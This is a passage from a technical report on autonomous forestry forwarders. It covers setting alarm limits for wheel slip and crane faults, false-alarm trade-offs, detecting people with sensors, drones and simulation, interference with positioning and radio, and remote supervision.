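| Disagreement | The operator wanted 35% and the forester 15%. The manufacturer chose 25% after trials on wet ground and recorded both objections |
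| Owner | A named control engineer at the manufacturer. The contractor may lower the limit for sensitive soil but may not raise it |
| Review date | 15 March 2027, before the spring thaw, and sooner after a missed event or a change of tyres, tracks or software |

The requirement reads: "When slip stays above 25% for 3 seconds while the forwarder drives with a full load in autonomous mode, the machine must stop and alert the supervisor."

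The 3 seconds are there because a wheel climbing over a rock travels further than the machine, so the calculated slip rises briefly even if the tyre grips perfectly. At 30% of the FORWARD machine's top speed in low gear, or 0.63 m/s, the wheels would turn through about 1.9 m in 3 seconds and the forwarder would advance about 1.4 m. That may be acceptable on firm ground but too far on a bog, which is one reason the contractor may choose a lower limit.

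The definition works only while both speeds are available. If the satellite receiver loses its signal under dense trees, the software must not treat the missing value as zero slip. The software needs another way to measure ground speed, or a separate rule that stops the machine. An empty forwarder or one without tracks needs its own limit.

The owner and the review date are easy to leave out, but without them nobody is responsible for noticing when the definition goes out of date. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* bases confidence that the set of hazards and scenarios is complete on continuous review by appropriate people at the right time. For this definition, the reviewers should include an operator who has supervised the machine, a forester who has seen the trail afterwards, and the engineer who set the limit.

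## Turning the definition into alarms

A definition of abnormal behaviour helps during work only if software can check it. The wheel-slip definition needed a single alarm limit, the value beyond which the supervisor gets a warning or the machine stops. Crane alarms are harder to define because a crane's pressures and speeds change with every log. Engineers can set fixed limits, compare measurements with a model's predictions, or train a program on recordings of normal work. The worn seal in a forwarder's lift cylinder, which makes the boom slowly sink, shows how these methods differ.

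### Fixed limits

A fixed limit for the sinking boom could work like this:

1. Engineers choose a signal, such as how far the boom tip sinks in ten seconds while the control valve stays shut.
2. Experts or the manual supply the largest acceptable value, for example 5 cm.
3. The software compares each new reading with that value.
4. If several readings in a row exceed the limit, the software raises an alarm.

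When an alarm uses a fixed limit, the supervisor can easily see why it went off, and a technician can repeat the measurement. But a fixed limit applies to one signal at a time, so it misses faults that show only in the relationship between signals. For example, a cylinder pressure of 12 MPa may be normal for a full grapple and far too high for an empty one, so a limit set high enough for the full grapple will miss the fault when the grapple is empty.

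The alarm also has to help people find the fault. Rönkkö (2013), in *Fault diagnostics in LOGSET forest machines*, reported that the control system on Logset's harvesters and forwarders gave too little information for efficient problem solving, and that people spent too much time looking for the faulty component.

*Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (Holly, Heel and colleagues, 2022) describes a detailed test of limits set by experts in industrial refrigeration, using 18 months of data from 34 sensors. The researchers derived a limit for each signal from control settings, failure logs and discussions with experts, and used a statistical range where the experts had no figure. A moment counted as anomalous only if at least 10 signals were beyond their limits.

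Holly and colleagues compared these limits with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its training data and reproduces unfamiliar data badly. The network flagged only 49% of what the limits flagged, while the limits flagged about 66% of what the network flagged. Both found the main anomaly, which also appeared in the failure logs. The expert limits caught it earlier, but their alarm kept switching off and on. It was active for only 62% of the time between the start and end of an anomaly, compared with 92% for the network. Holly and colleagues treated the expert limits as the correct answers while acknowledging that the limits contain errors, so we can't tell from the test which method was right when the two disagreed. On a forwarder, the software could keep an early alarm active until a person has dealt with it.

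### Comparing measurements with predictions

Nurmi and Mattila (2012), in *Detection and Isolation of Leakage and Valve Faults in Hydraulic Systems*, tested the prediction method on a laboratory boom moved by one hydraulic cylinder:

1. Sensors measure the boom angle, the supply pressure and the pressure on each side of the piston.
2. A mathematical model predicts the two cylinder pressures from the supply pressure, the signal sent to the valve, and the boom's position and speed.
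3. The software subtracts each predicted pressure from the measured one. The difference is the residual, which should stay close to zero on a healthy machine.
4. It averages the residual over five seconds to remove brief errors.
5. It compares the average with a limit that rises with pressure, because the model's errors were larger on the side with the higher pressure.
6. It uses the pattern of residuals to suggest a cause. A leak out of one side of the cylinder lowers the pressure there, while a leak past the piston lowers it on one side and raises it on the other.

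With the average pressure *p* in MPa, the limit was

*limit = 0.012 + 0.0004 × p²*

The software therefore tolerated an average residual of 0.022 MPa at 5 MPa and 0.052 MPa at 10 MPa. Because the model uses the measured movement of the boom, it does not need the weight of the load as an input. This is useful for a crane that picks up logs of unknown weight.

The researchers created leaks by opening small valves. The smallest leak they could detect was 0.17 litres a minute on the lower-pressure side of the piston, about 5% of the flow through the control valve, and about 0.40 litres a minute on the higher-pressure side. They could detect a leak past the piston, like the one from the worn seal, at just under 0.50 litres a minute. When both sides leaked at once, the software detected one leak within about a second but took more than 30 seconds to detect the other.

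Because the researchers set the residuals to zero in situations where they knew the model was unreliable, such as when the pressure on one side was close to zero, the software would miss a fault that showed only then. It also could not distinguish a leak past the piston from a valve that opened too little until the valve changed direction, so a crane may have to stop before anyone knows which part has failed.

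Accuracy also falls on more complicated machines. *On Increasing the Automation Level of Heavy-Duty Hydraulic Manipulators with Condition Monitoring* (Nurmi, 2017) reports that an earlier method detected pressure sensor errors of 0.1 MPa on a simple test rig. On a commercial crane with a more complex valve, Nurmi's method could detect errors of 0.3–0.5 MPa in some cases. It also needed pressure measurements that not every crane provides. The models leave out friction, so they cannot detect a joint that is getting stiffer.

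A manufacturer could build on existing models. Salykov (2025) developed a mathematical model of the inner boom of a Palfinger forestry crane, including its control valve and the valve that protects against a burst hose. The model is meant for controlling the crane, so engineers would still have to find out how well it reveals faults. TU Dresden's *Adaptive model-based fault detection* describes research into models simple enough to run on the limited computers of mobile machines.

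### Training a model on normal work

A trained model replaces the equations with examples:

1. Engineers record healthy machines in different seasons, with different loads and on different ground.
2. They divide the recordings into operating states, such as lifting a log or lowering an empty grapple.
3. A program learns the usual combination of signals in each state.
4. During work, it calculates how far new readings are from the nearest normal pattern.
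5. Engineers set a limit on that distance, for example one that 99% of normal recordings kept out of the training stay below.

Mobility Engineering Tech's *Identifying Operating States for Equipment and System Diagnostics* describes a test of this idea on a mobile machine with a boom. The distance was generally greater when the researchers simulated internal leaks in the pump and control valve, and averaging made the difference clearer. Engineers have to set the limits separately for each application.

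The model will miss the worn seal if the machine already had it during the training recordings. It may also raise an alarm during harmless work that is missing from its examples. Records from manned machines can also be misleading. Humphrey, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *CAN Bus Joystick Data to Assess Operator Workload*, counted about 108 joystick movements per grab on a forwarder. They attributed some of the handling to misaligned logs or debris in the piles, so an unusually high count could come from the harvester's work rather than a problem with the forwarder.

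At least one forestry study applies this kind of method to working machines, though to their engines rather than their cranes. Almeida, da Silva and Simões (2025), in *Harvester Maintenance Prediction Tool*, collected two months of data from four harvesters in Brazil. They reduced 232,914 records to 12,212 and used signals such as fuel rate, oil pressure and battery voltage. Five anomaly detection programs examined each record, which counted as anomalous if at least three flagged it. The researchers used the result to sort records into "no maintenance", "maintenance" and "urgent maintenance", then trained other programs to predict the category. The best had an accuracy of 0.933.

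This figure measures agreement with labels that other programs produced, not with faults that a mechanic confirmed. The researchers also removed outliers before searching for anomalies, which may have discarded some signs of real faults. Their small test set had equal numbers of the three categories, although the categories were very unequal in the full data. The accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a contractor would get.

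### AORO's position errors

The AORO forwarder trial is one of the few sources of crane results for testing an alarm limit. La Hera and colleagues published the difference between the estimated and actual position of each of the 23 logs the software detected. The largest error in a successful grab was 475 mm, while the errors in the two failed grabs were 684 and 743 mm.

Half the grapple's opening, 700 mm, seems a natural limit. The table applies that and four lower limits to the published errors.

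| Limit | Failed grabs detected, out of 2 | False alarms, out of 21 successful grabs |
|---|---|---|
| 700 mm | 1 | 0 |
| 500 mm | 2 | 0 |
| 450 mm | 2 | 1 |
| 400 mm | 2 | 4 |
| 300 mm | 2 | 9 |

The 700 mm limit misses a failure because it ignores the log's thickness. If a 250 mm thick log has to fit entirely inside the grapple, its centre can be at most 575 mm from the grapple's centre. This limit would also have separated the successes from the failures, and it has the advantage of being based on the size of the equipment.

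The 500 mm limit looks perfect only because it was chosen after the results were known. Any limit between 476 and 684 mm would have done equally well, because no grab in the trial produced a value in that range. The limit detected both failures and raised no false alarms in 21 successful grabs, but these results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 34% and a false-alarm rate as high as about 15%.

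In 19 of the 23 cases, the sideways error had the same sign, and the average offset in that direction was about 23 cm. This suggests a common cause, such as a badly aligned camera, and correcting it may be a better remedy than an alarm. An engineer should look for such a cause before deciding how much error to tolerate. A running average over ten or twenty grabs could reveal this pattern, which a limit on each grab would miss.

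A more basic problem is that a working forwarder cannot measure its true position error. In the trial, the crane paused above each log for a second while two external cameras took pictures, and the researchers measured the error from those pictures. If the machine could make this measurement itself, it could correct the crane's aim instead of raising an alarm. An alarm for missed logs therefore needs a substitute signal.

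The weight in the grapple is a good candidate. *Field setup and assessment of a cloud data based crane scale* describes a method that estimates the weight a forwarder crane is moving, mainly from the pressure in its inner-boom cylinder. Suppose a 90 kg log hangs 6 m from the boom's pivot, and a cylinder with a 10 cm piston pushes at a distance of 0.4 m from it. The log adds about 1.7 MPa to the cylinder pressure. A sensor error of 0.5 MPa would change the estimated weight by about 27 kg, so the software could still detect the log. It would have to wait until the grapple stopped swinging, and it would detect a missed log only after the attempt, but early enough for the crane to try again.

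If the camera's repeated estimates of a log's position vary widely, that could serve as a warning before the crane moves, and the machine could stop and measure again. But a badly aligned camera can give the same wrong position every time, so a small spread does not prove that the position is right.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a forwarder completes 600 crane cycles in a day and 1% of them are abnormal, and that the detector catches 90% of the abnormal cycles and raises a false alarm in 5% of the normal ones.

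| | Number of cycles | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 6 | About 5 |
| Normal | 594 | About 30 |
| Total | 600 | About 35 |

Only about 15% of the alarms are true. If the supervisor needs two minutes to check each alarm, the false ones take up an hour a day for a single forwarder. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

The same problem occurred in practice with packaging machines. *Dynamic Classifier Auditing by Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (Mateo, Vila-Francés and colleagues, 2024) examined a program that predicted each day whether a machine needed a technician, which was true on only 1.3% of days. The program ranked days well in tests but produced many false alarms in use. Its average F1 score was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a program scores high only if it finds most of the faults and most of its alarms are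 correct.

The researchers added two anomaly detectors that checked the program's output and had to agree before the program called a technician. The average score across 23 machines rose to 0.48, but individual machines' scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.78. A manufacturer should therefore report results for each forwarder as well as the fleet average.

Requiring two signals to agree could also help on a crane. If two independent checks each had the detection and false-alarm rates in the example, an alarm that required both would catch about five of the six abnormal cycles and raise only one or two false alarms. Real checks are rarely independent, though, especially if they use the same pressure sensor.

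### Weighing a missed fault against a needless stop

The best limit depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that something is wrong, given the current reading. Let *M* be the cost of missing a fault and *S* the cost of a needless stop. If a timely stop prevents the whole loss, the machine should stop when

*q × M > (1 − q) × S*, or *q > S ÷ (S + M)*

If missing a fault and stopping needlessly are equally serious mistakes, the machine should stop only when a fault is more likely than not. If missing a fault is 99 times as serious, a 1% probability of a fault is enough to justify stopping. As missed faults become more serious, the limit should move closer to normal readings, even though this causes more false alarms.

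The next table applies this to the same 600 cycles, six of them abnormal. The €5 cost of a needless stop and the detection rates are illustrative.

| | Sensitive limit | Tolerant limit |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cycles detected | 90% | 60% |
| False alarms in normal cycles | 5% | 0.5% |
| Missed faults per day | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Needless stops per day | 30 | 3 |
| Daily cost if a missed fault costs €20 | €162 | €63 |
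| Daily cost if a missed fault costs €500 | €450 | €1,215 |

Moving from the tolerant to the sensitive limit prevents 1.8 missed faults but adds 27 needless stops, so the sensitive limit is better when a missed fault costs more than 15 times as much as a needless stop. It is therefore the better choice for an expensive problem, such as a leak that could ruin a pump, but not for a cheap one, such as a log left on the ground.

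The calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the thirtieth in a day may do more harm than the first because the supervisor has begun to ignore alarms. Almeida and colleagues warn that false alarms can also lead managers to schedule unnecessary maintenance and keep the harvester out of production.

Using two limits can reduce the conflict. Nurmi proposes that a minor fault, such as a slowly growing leak inside a cylinder, should trigger a warning to the operator, while a severe one, such as oil leaking out of the system, should quickly stop the machine. On a forwarder, the warning could be delayed until the crane has put down its log.

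This calculation works for lost production and repair costs, but limits that protect people have to come from the risk assessment.

### Testing before the alarms go live

Testing should start with faults that engineers create on purpose. They can open a small valve to imitate a leak, add a false offset to a sensor signal or give the crane a log position that is half a metre off. Rebic (2019), in *Detection of Hydraulic Cylinder Leakage*, first checked a model of a laboratory crane without faults and then introduced leaks. Without that first check, an engineer could mistake an error in the model for a fault in the crane.

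Some faults are too expensive or dangerous to create on a real machine. VTT, a Finnish research centre, found that fault data was difficult to collect from machines in pilot use during a short project, and slow and expensive to collect in a laboratory. In *Fault Classifer Design for Hydraulic Cylinder Drive Using Mathematical Fault Models*, Vidqvist (2006) writes that simulation is sometimes the only feasible way to set the limits.

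But simulation can make a detector look better than it is. Nurmi and Mattila tested leaks on the real boom but simulated the valve faults. In the simulations, the prediction model was accurate enough to keep the residuals near zero when there was no fault. A real crane with cold oil and worn joints would not match its model so closely.

The next test is to replay recordings from real work and count the alarms. The recordings should come from days and machines that were not used to set the limit, and the software should use only data that would have been available at the time. Holly and colleagues trained their network partly on data from after some of the test periods. This is a common way to use a small dataset, but it does not reproduce the conditions on a new machine, which has no later data to train on.

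After that, the detector can run on working forwarders and record each alarm without showing it to the supervisor. The existing safety functions stay active. Experts then sort the alarms into true and false. They also need to look for faults that caused no alarm, for example by walking the trail and counting the logs left behind.

Expert feedback can help reduce false alarms. *DETECTA 2.0* (2024) describes a system for a milling machine in which experts checked and labelled anomalies, and engineers used their feedback to improve the models. The false-positive ratio fell from 40% in the first phase to 10% in the second, although other changes to the system may have contributed.

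The length of the trial depends on how often the fault occurs. A detector has to catch about 30 faults in a row before we can be reasonably confident that it misses fewer than 10% of them. A forwarder that misses six grabs a day would provide enough cases in a week. A hydraulic fault that occurs once a month would take two and a half years, so most of the evidence has to come from deliberately created faults.

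### Who may change a limit

After a week of false alarms, a contractor will probably want to loosen the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit protects. A manufacturer could divide the authority like this:

| Purpose of the limit | Example | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Grapple weight below which the software reports a missed log | The contractor, within a range the manufacturer has tested |
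| Maintenance | Sinking speed at which the software asks for a new cylinder seal | A service technician, with the manufacturer's approval |
| Safety | Distance at which the crane stops for a person | Only the manufacturer, after a new risk assessment |

The web tool from the Brazilian harvester study lets users choose the percentages at which it recommends maintenance. This is reasonable for planning a workshop visit.

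Whoever changes a limit should record the old and new values, the reason and the software version. Before the change takes effect, an engineer should replay the same faults and normal recordings with both values. The engineer should also check that the unwanted alarms were false, since a seal starting to wear can cause a series of brief alarms before the leak is obvious.

Retraining a model counts as a change even if the number on the screen stays the same. A distance of 10 from normal may be rare under the old model and common under the new one. The new model therefore needs its own silent trial, and the manufacturer should keep the old model so it can go back if the new one misses a fault.

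## Detecting people near the machine

A limit on how close the crane may come to a person works only if the machine can detect that person. Unlike a factory or a gated mine, a logging site has no entrance where access can be controlled. A contractor would need about 900 m of tape to surround a square clear-cut of five hectares, and would have to do the same at every new site. Berry pickers and hunters can arrive from any direction, and they haven't been trained to keep away from a crane.

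People in a forest may also be hard to detect because they are crouching or are hidden behind a spruce, in a ditch or on the far side of a ridge. *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (Mohamad, Avula et al., 2024) states that forests lack the connected infrastructure that supports autonomous machines elsewhere, so the machines on a site have to rely on communicating with each other.

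### Four ways to protect people

EU law requires an enclosed zone, devices that detect people, or both. A contractor can add a drone or a human lookout. The table roughly compares these options for a logging site.

| Measure | Where it works well | Where it falls short | What it leaves to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed area | Landings and forest roads, where a barrier can block the way in | People can walk in through the trees | Checking that the area is empty before the start, and stopping the machine if someone enters |
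| Sensors on the machine | Open ground close to the machine | Trunks, piles and ridges block the view, and snow or mud can cover the lens | Finding out why the machine stopped and whether it is safe to restart |
| Drone | Behind piles and ridges on a clear-cut | Dense canopy, strong wind and short battery life | Keeping the machine still while the drone is away, unless the machine does this by itself |
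| Human lookout | Unusual situations, such as a child running after a dog | Darkness, large sites and long shifts | Staying in contact with the lookout and acting on warnings |

A lookout should have a stop button, because a radio call to the supervisor takes several seconds. Posting a lookout uses up much of the labour that automation was supposed to save, so it suits trials better than daily work.

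The value of a warning depends on who receives it. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a farm robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. It assumes that harm occurs once a person comes within 3 m, and that an ordinary detector has a 70% chance of noticing someone 3 to 7 m away and a 40% chance further out. In the model, a person who knows the risk often turns back, while a curious person who doesn't know it keeps walking.

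In a simplified calculation with these inputs, a detector that gets one independent chance in each of the two outer zones misses 18% of the people who walk all the way in. Someone who knows the risk would come within 3 m undetected a little over 1% of the time, compared with 18% for the curious person. With a detector that is 99% accurate in both zones, the curious person's figure falls to 0.01%. Signs and sirens can therefore do a lot to protect trained forestry workers, but protecting the public depends much more on the detector. The two chances are unlikely to be independent in a forest, since the same ridge may hide a person in both zones.

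### What sensors can find among trees

Some products already detect people around manned machines. *Forest Technology on New Paths*, an overview by the trade fair INTERFORST, describes camera systems for harvesters and forwarders that warn the operator or stop the machine when somebody is in a blind spot. In Austria, researchers at TU Graz and their partners have built a prototype crane that loads logs onto a lorry while workers watch from outside the danger zone. The German science news service idw reports that a follow-up project is meant to add sensors that detect people approaching that zone.

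Laser scanners measure distance well, but leaves and branches block their beams. In *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (Jain and Kothari, 2026), a ground-based scanner penetrated vegetation too poorly to help much in detecting objects behind it. Combining ordinary and thermal images made people easier to see in low-contrast scenes. Even in the open, a scanner may return few points from a person, a problem that *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports at only 10 m in orchards. Detecting the reflective strips on high-visibility vests worked well within 4 m, but it fails if something covers the strips, and berry pickers are unlikely to be wearing any.

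Drones can look behind obstacles, but a person seen from high up covers only a few pixels. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, filmed people beside a trail and counted how often the software ranked a person among the 16 spots most likely to be people. With the best set-up, it did so in 92% of samples for someone in red walking on bright gravel, filmed from about 117 m. For a person in earth-toned clothes who stayed still, the rate was 0 to 7.5% from heights of 60 m and above. A bright vest raised the rate to as much as 95% at 60 m and 100% at 90 m, but it was still a third or less at 117 m.

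This was a small test at one site, and pose, clothing, height and cover all changed between clips, so it cannot show which mattered most. A drone guarding a forwarder could also fly lower, although it would cover less ground. Still, a hunter in green clothes sitting against a tree is a realistic visitor to a logging site and close to the worst case in the test.

Thermal cameras are better at finding hidden people under some conditions. Venkat and Anjali describe earlier work by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, whose drone combined thermal images from along its flight path to suppress the leaves between the camera and the people below. It found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. However, the drone flew at about 1 m/s, and the method only works if people stay still and are warmer than their surroundings. It is therefore more suitable for checking a site before the machine starts than for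 stopping a crane when somebody walks up to it.

Some published scores also leave out the people who are hardest to find. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026) used drone pictures to reconstruct the ground beneath the trees, but in three of the scenes some people remained hidden. Its detection scores count only people who were at least partly visible in the reconstruction, whereas a safety assessment would need to count the hidden people as misses.

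A forwarder's cameras record the forest from the side, so developers also need images taken from below the canopy. *ForestPersons* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides 96,482 such images from ground level and low altitude, with labels for each person's pose and visibility. The dataset was made for finding missing people, but a forestry team could use the visibility labels to measure how quickly a detector gets worse as trunks and bushes cover more of the body.

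### The AGRARSENSE worksite

AGRARSENSE, which ran from January 2023 to February 2026, was the largest public effort to combine these views on a logging site. It had about 50 partners and a budget of about €51 million, although forestry was only one of its seven areas. Komatsu Forest coordinated the project and led the forestry part.

Mohamad and colleagues, researchers at the Swedish institute RISE, set out to investigate whether a drone could help an autonomous forwarder detect people close by. The plan was for a person to operate the harvester as usual while the forwarder carried the logs to the landing and the drone watched the work from above. In their example, a terrain obstacle hides a person from the forwarder but not from the drone.

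If the forwarder depends on the drone to detect people, the drone becomes part of the safety function. Its camera, software, battery and radio link all have to work, and the forwarder needs data on where the camera is pointing. If the drone reports a person's position with an error of 5 m, the forwarder must keep 5 m further away. The drone can also create hazards. Umeå University's *Drones in Forestry*, a research project that started in September 2026, examines the risks that arise when several kinds of drones work in the same forest and how people and machines share responsibility.

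By the end of 2024, the partners were preparing field tests of an autonomous shuttle that carries timber from the harvester to the roadside, according to the EU's project summary on CORDIS, *Smart, digitalized components and systems for data-based Agriculture and Forestry*. *Digital Solutions for Forestry* (Saloniemi, 2026) collects results from Lapland University of Applied Sciences and RISE, including a test of person detection and emergency braking in a simulated forest. The researchers used cameras only on the shuttle, so the drone's contribution to safety remains a promising idea without a published detection rate.

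### Harm without a fault

A machine can injure someone even when every part works as designed. The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 calls protection against this *safety of the intended functionality*. The standard covers cases where the sensors cannot detect a danger, the software misinterprets their data, or the machine responds badly to a situation its designers did not foresee. Mohamad and colleagues found no equivalent standard for machinery, so AGRARSENSE explored how to adapt the road standard to forestry.

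The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they can lead to harm. Engineers first reduce the risk in known harmful situations, then look for unknown ones through analysis and varied testing. The log pile below is the kind of situation they should find before a walker encounters it. All the measurements are illustrative.

A driverless forwarder is unloading at the landing. Its camera is 2.5 m above the ground, and the top of the log pile is 1.5 m high and 6 m away. A walker crouches behind the pile to tie a shoelace. The camera's line of sight over the pile drops 1 m for every 6 m of distance, so the pile hides anyone crouching to a height of 1 m less than 3 m behind it. The crane sets down the next log, which rolls off the far side and hits the walker.

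A technician who inspected the machine afterwards would find nothing to repair. The lens was clean, and the software correctly reported no person in the picture. The stop function may even have met performance level d, which does not cover blind spots.

If the walker had been standing 1 m behind the pile, about 40 cm of a person 1.75 m tall would have been visible, enough to show the head and shoulders. Software trained mainly on pictures of whole people might have mistaken the head and shoulders for the end of a log. Training it on more pictures of partly hidden people could correct that mistake, but would not help it detect the crouching walker, who does not appear in the picture.

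Raising the camera to 4 m would shrink the hidden strip for a crouching person from 3 m to 1.2 m, and a drone overhead might remove it. The software could also treat any hidden ground as occupied and keep the crane from placing logs where they could roll onto it. This rule works even with a mediocre detector. But almost every pile has hidden ground behind it, so the forwarder would often have to wait for another view or unload somewhere else.

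The supervisor provides no safeguard here if their only view comes from the same camera. A useful display would shade the areas that no sensor covers, so that the supervisor does not assume the landing is empty just because nobody appears in the picture.

### Testing in a simulated forest

Developers should not ask volunteers to crouch behind log piles in front of an unproven machine, and there are few recordings of people at forestry sites in different weather, seasons and terrain. A simulator lets engineers place a virtual person anywhere and repeat the same encounter with different light or speed.

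The Lapland team built its simulator with Unreal Engine 5, software for making computer games. For the tests, the team made a digital copy of a forest at Vindeln in northern Sweden, using drone data for the shape of the ground and the height of the trees. The team also made 30 laser scans of a smaller area with a large boulder and reconstructed that part by hand. Cameras on a virtual shuttle sent pictures to detection software, which could order an emergency stop.

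In each test, the shuttle drove at about 5 km/h along a mapped corridor until a human figure entered the zone ahead of it. The engineers based the size of this zone on the shuttle's longest stopping distance and the sensors' field of view. The software was supposed to stop the shuttle when it detected the figure or when its perception confidence fell too low.

Saloniemi reports that the software missed nobody in 50 runs. On average, it took 73 milliseconds from detection to the stop command, and the shuttle stopped 12.11 m from the figure. The shuttle moves only about 10 cm during those 73 milliseconds, so the computing delay hardly matters. The delay before detection matters far more, but this test does not measure it because timing starts only when the software detects the person.

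The result is encouraging for slow driving in clear daylight, the only conditions tested. Even if the 50 runs were a fair sample of real encounters, they would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The average distance does not show how close the shuttle came in its worst run. Saloniemi gives no rate of false stops, which a contractor would need to judge whether the shuttle could get any work done. The test involved a moving shuttle, so it does not show whether a detector could protect people from a crane.

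The usefulness of the 50 runs depends on how closely the simulator resembles a forest. RISE tested the camera first, photographing a colour chart in a laboratory under lamps it had measured, then copying the chart and lighting into the simulator. The virtual camera's colour error was between 2.56 and 3.36 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable. The real camera's error varied more because of the lamps' spectrum.

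The researchers repeated the comparison outdoors at Vindeln on a cloudy autumn day. The match was acceptable in most simulated seasons but noticeably worse in autumn. This problem, which a laboratory test alone would not have revealed, came from the simulated trees rather than the virtual camera. The trees did not shed their leaves realistically, and their foliage was too uniform in colour. The team then refined the vegetation and added a requirement for adjustable leaf colour.

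A person detector needs more than accurate colour. Mohamad and colleagues list other things to validate, including rain and snow, terrain, the way people move and how obstacles block the view. The number of trees is one example. In a separate study near Rovaniemi in Finland, the Lapland team used a program to count trees in three-dimensional models made from drone pictures. The program detected about half the measured tree density at one site and a fifth or less at another. A simulated forest based on such counts would have too few trunks blocking the view of people, so a detector would perform better in it than in the real forest.

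The choice of test pictures can have the same effect. A detector trained on *SimForest* (2025), a set of 5,000 pictures from the Vindeln simulation, scored 0.92 out of 1 for finding tree trunks, but this score does not measure how well it finds people. Saloniemi adds that a quality check removed pictures in which objects were extremely hidden or hard to see. Removing them makes sense for training a trunk detector, but a safety test needs to include them.

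A direct check would compare the detector's results on real and simulated pictures. Engineers could park the real shuttle at Vindeln, put a dummy in 50 marked places and take a picture of each. They would then recreate those scenes in the simulator. If the detector found the dummy in all 50 simulated pictures but only 42 real ones, the simulation would be too easy, and the eight disagreements would show where to improve it. The engineers should set the acceptable difference before they see the results.

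They would also have to repeat the check in forests not used to develop the detector. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's sensitivity at one location and tried it at others, where it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. A forwarder moves to a new site much more often than a factory robot, so its manufacturer cannot rely on tuning the detector to one place.

### Interference with positioning, cameras and radio

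A detector can also fail because something interferes with its signals. The interference may be an attack or an accident, as when two radios use similar frequencies, and the effect on safety may be the same either way. Mohamad and colleagues found very little research on cybersecurity in forestry, so they drew on research on mining and road vehicles. The forestry consequences in the table are examples.

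| What goes wrong | Possible consequence on a logging site | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| A false satellite signal shifts the forwarder's position | The forwarder leaves the closed area while its map shows it inside | Compare the position with wheel rotation and landmarks, and stop if they disagree |
| A strong light or electronic interference spoils the camera picture | The software does not detect a person | Use a second type of sensor, and stop if the picture becomes unusable |
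| Interference blocks the radio link | The drone's warning does not reach the forwarder | Allow movement only while fresh "area clear" messages keep arriving |

The last row shows why message design matters. If the drone transmits only when it detects a person, the forwarder cannot distinguish a blocked warning from an empty forest. Sending messages at regular intervals solves this, but the forwarder then stops more often where radio coverage is poor. A false position is harder to deal with than a missing one because it can look normal.

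To find out what is special about forestry, Mohamad and colleagues held a workshop with eight safety and cybersecurity experts and two forestry experts. The experts listed remote locations with limited connectivity, natural disasters and heavy machinery among the characteristics a risk assessment should consider. Poor connectivity makes interference harder to spot, because the supervisor may assume that a lost signal is caused by the usual bad coverage. It also limits how quickly a security team elsewhere can respond, so the machine must be able to reach a safe state without outside help.

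Few people are experts in machine safety, cybersecurity and forestry at once. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, therefore tested whether a language model could help. They ran Llama 2 on local computers to keep project data private and gave it access to 33 documents, including a risk assessment from the railway sector. Twelve safety and cybersecurity experts, 11 of them from the same company, tried it on the AGRARSENSE site and evaluated a risk assessment it generated.

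None of the experts considered the generated assessment trustworthy. Some of the risk scores seemed arbitrary, and the document linked each threat to a single component, such as the drone or the shuttle. This is a serious error because, on this site, interference with the drone's radio can cause the shuttle to hit somebody. Still, ten of the 12 said they would use the tool to support their work, and nine saw value in using it to review an existing assessment. That use is safer because a false suggestion wastes some of an expert's time, while a good one may reveal a hazard the team has missed.

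Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the models available in 2026, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. A team that wants to use a newer model could remove a few known hazards from an old risk assessment and count how many of them the model finds.

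## Supervising from a distance

When a detector stops a forwarder after detecting a person, a supervisor has to check what happened and decide whether the machine can restart. The supervisor may be in the cab, beside the machine or in an office many kilometres away. Working from a distance is safer and more comfortable, and it lets one person supervise several machines. But a remote supervisor misses much of what an operator in the cab sees, hears and feels without trying.

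Most of the forestry evidence comes from studies of remote control rather than supervision of autonomous machines. A supervisor who only watches and sends a stop command can tolerate more delay than someone steering a crane, but both depend on the same cameras and radio links.

### The cab, the ground and the remote room

The table is a rough comparison of the three places a supervisor can work from.

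| | In the cab | Beside the machine | In a remote room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | The crane and the ground, with natural depth | The whole machine, but from one side at a time | Whatever the cameras show, which may include areas hidden from the cab |
| Heard | The engine, pumps and cracking wood | The same sounds, mixed with wind and other machines | Nothing, unless the machine has a microphone |
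| Felt | Tilt, jolts and vibration | How soft the ground is underfoot | Nothing |
| Main drawback | Hours of vibration, and exposure to the machine's own hazards | Exposure to the crane, thrown objects and the weather | Dependence on cameras and a radio link |
| Machines per person | One | Usually one | Possibly several |

A supervisor walking beside the machine has to keep up with it over stumps and branches and stay out of reach of the crane, which makes it hard to judge exactly where the grapple is. Supervising a single forwarder this way also saves no labour, so it mainly suits trials and short tasks.

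### Why early remote-controlled harvesters did not sell

In March 2006, researchers at Skogforsk tested Besten, a cabless harvester that worked with two manned carriers. A driver in one of the carriers operated it by remote control. Besten placed the logs directly on the carrier, so nobody had to pick them up from the ground. Bergkvist, Nordén and Lundström (2006), in *Besten med virkeskurir*, called the results very promising and considered the system competitive in large timber close to a road.

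Six years later, nobody was manufacturing Besten. In *Direktlastande system*, a later evaluation, Bergkvist (2012) found that felling took 30% longer than with an ordinary harvester because of problems positioning the carriers and processing the stems. Drivers had trouble seeing well enough to position the harvester, and the view got worse as the carrier filled because Besten then had to strip the branches at an upward angle.

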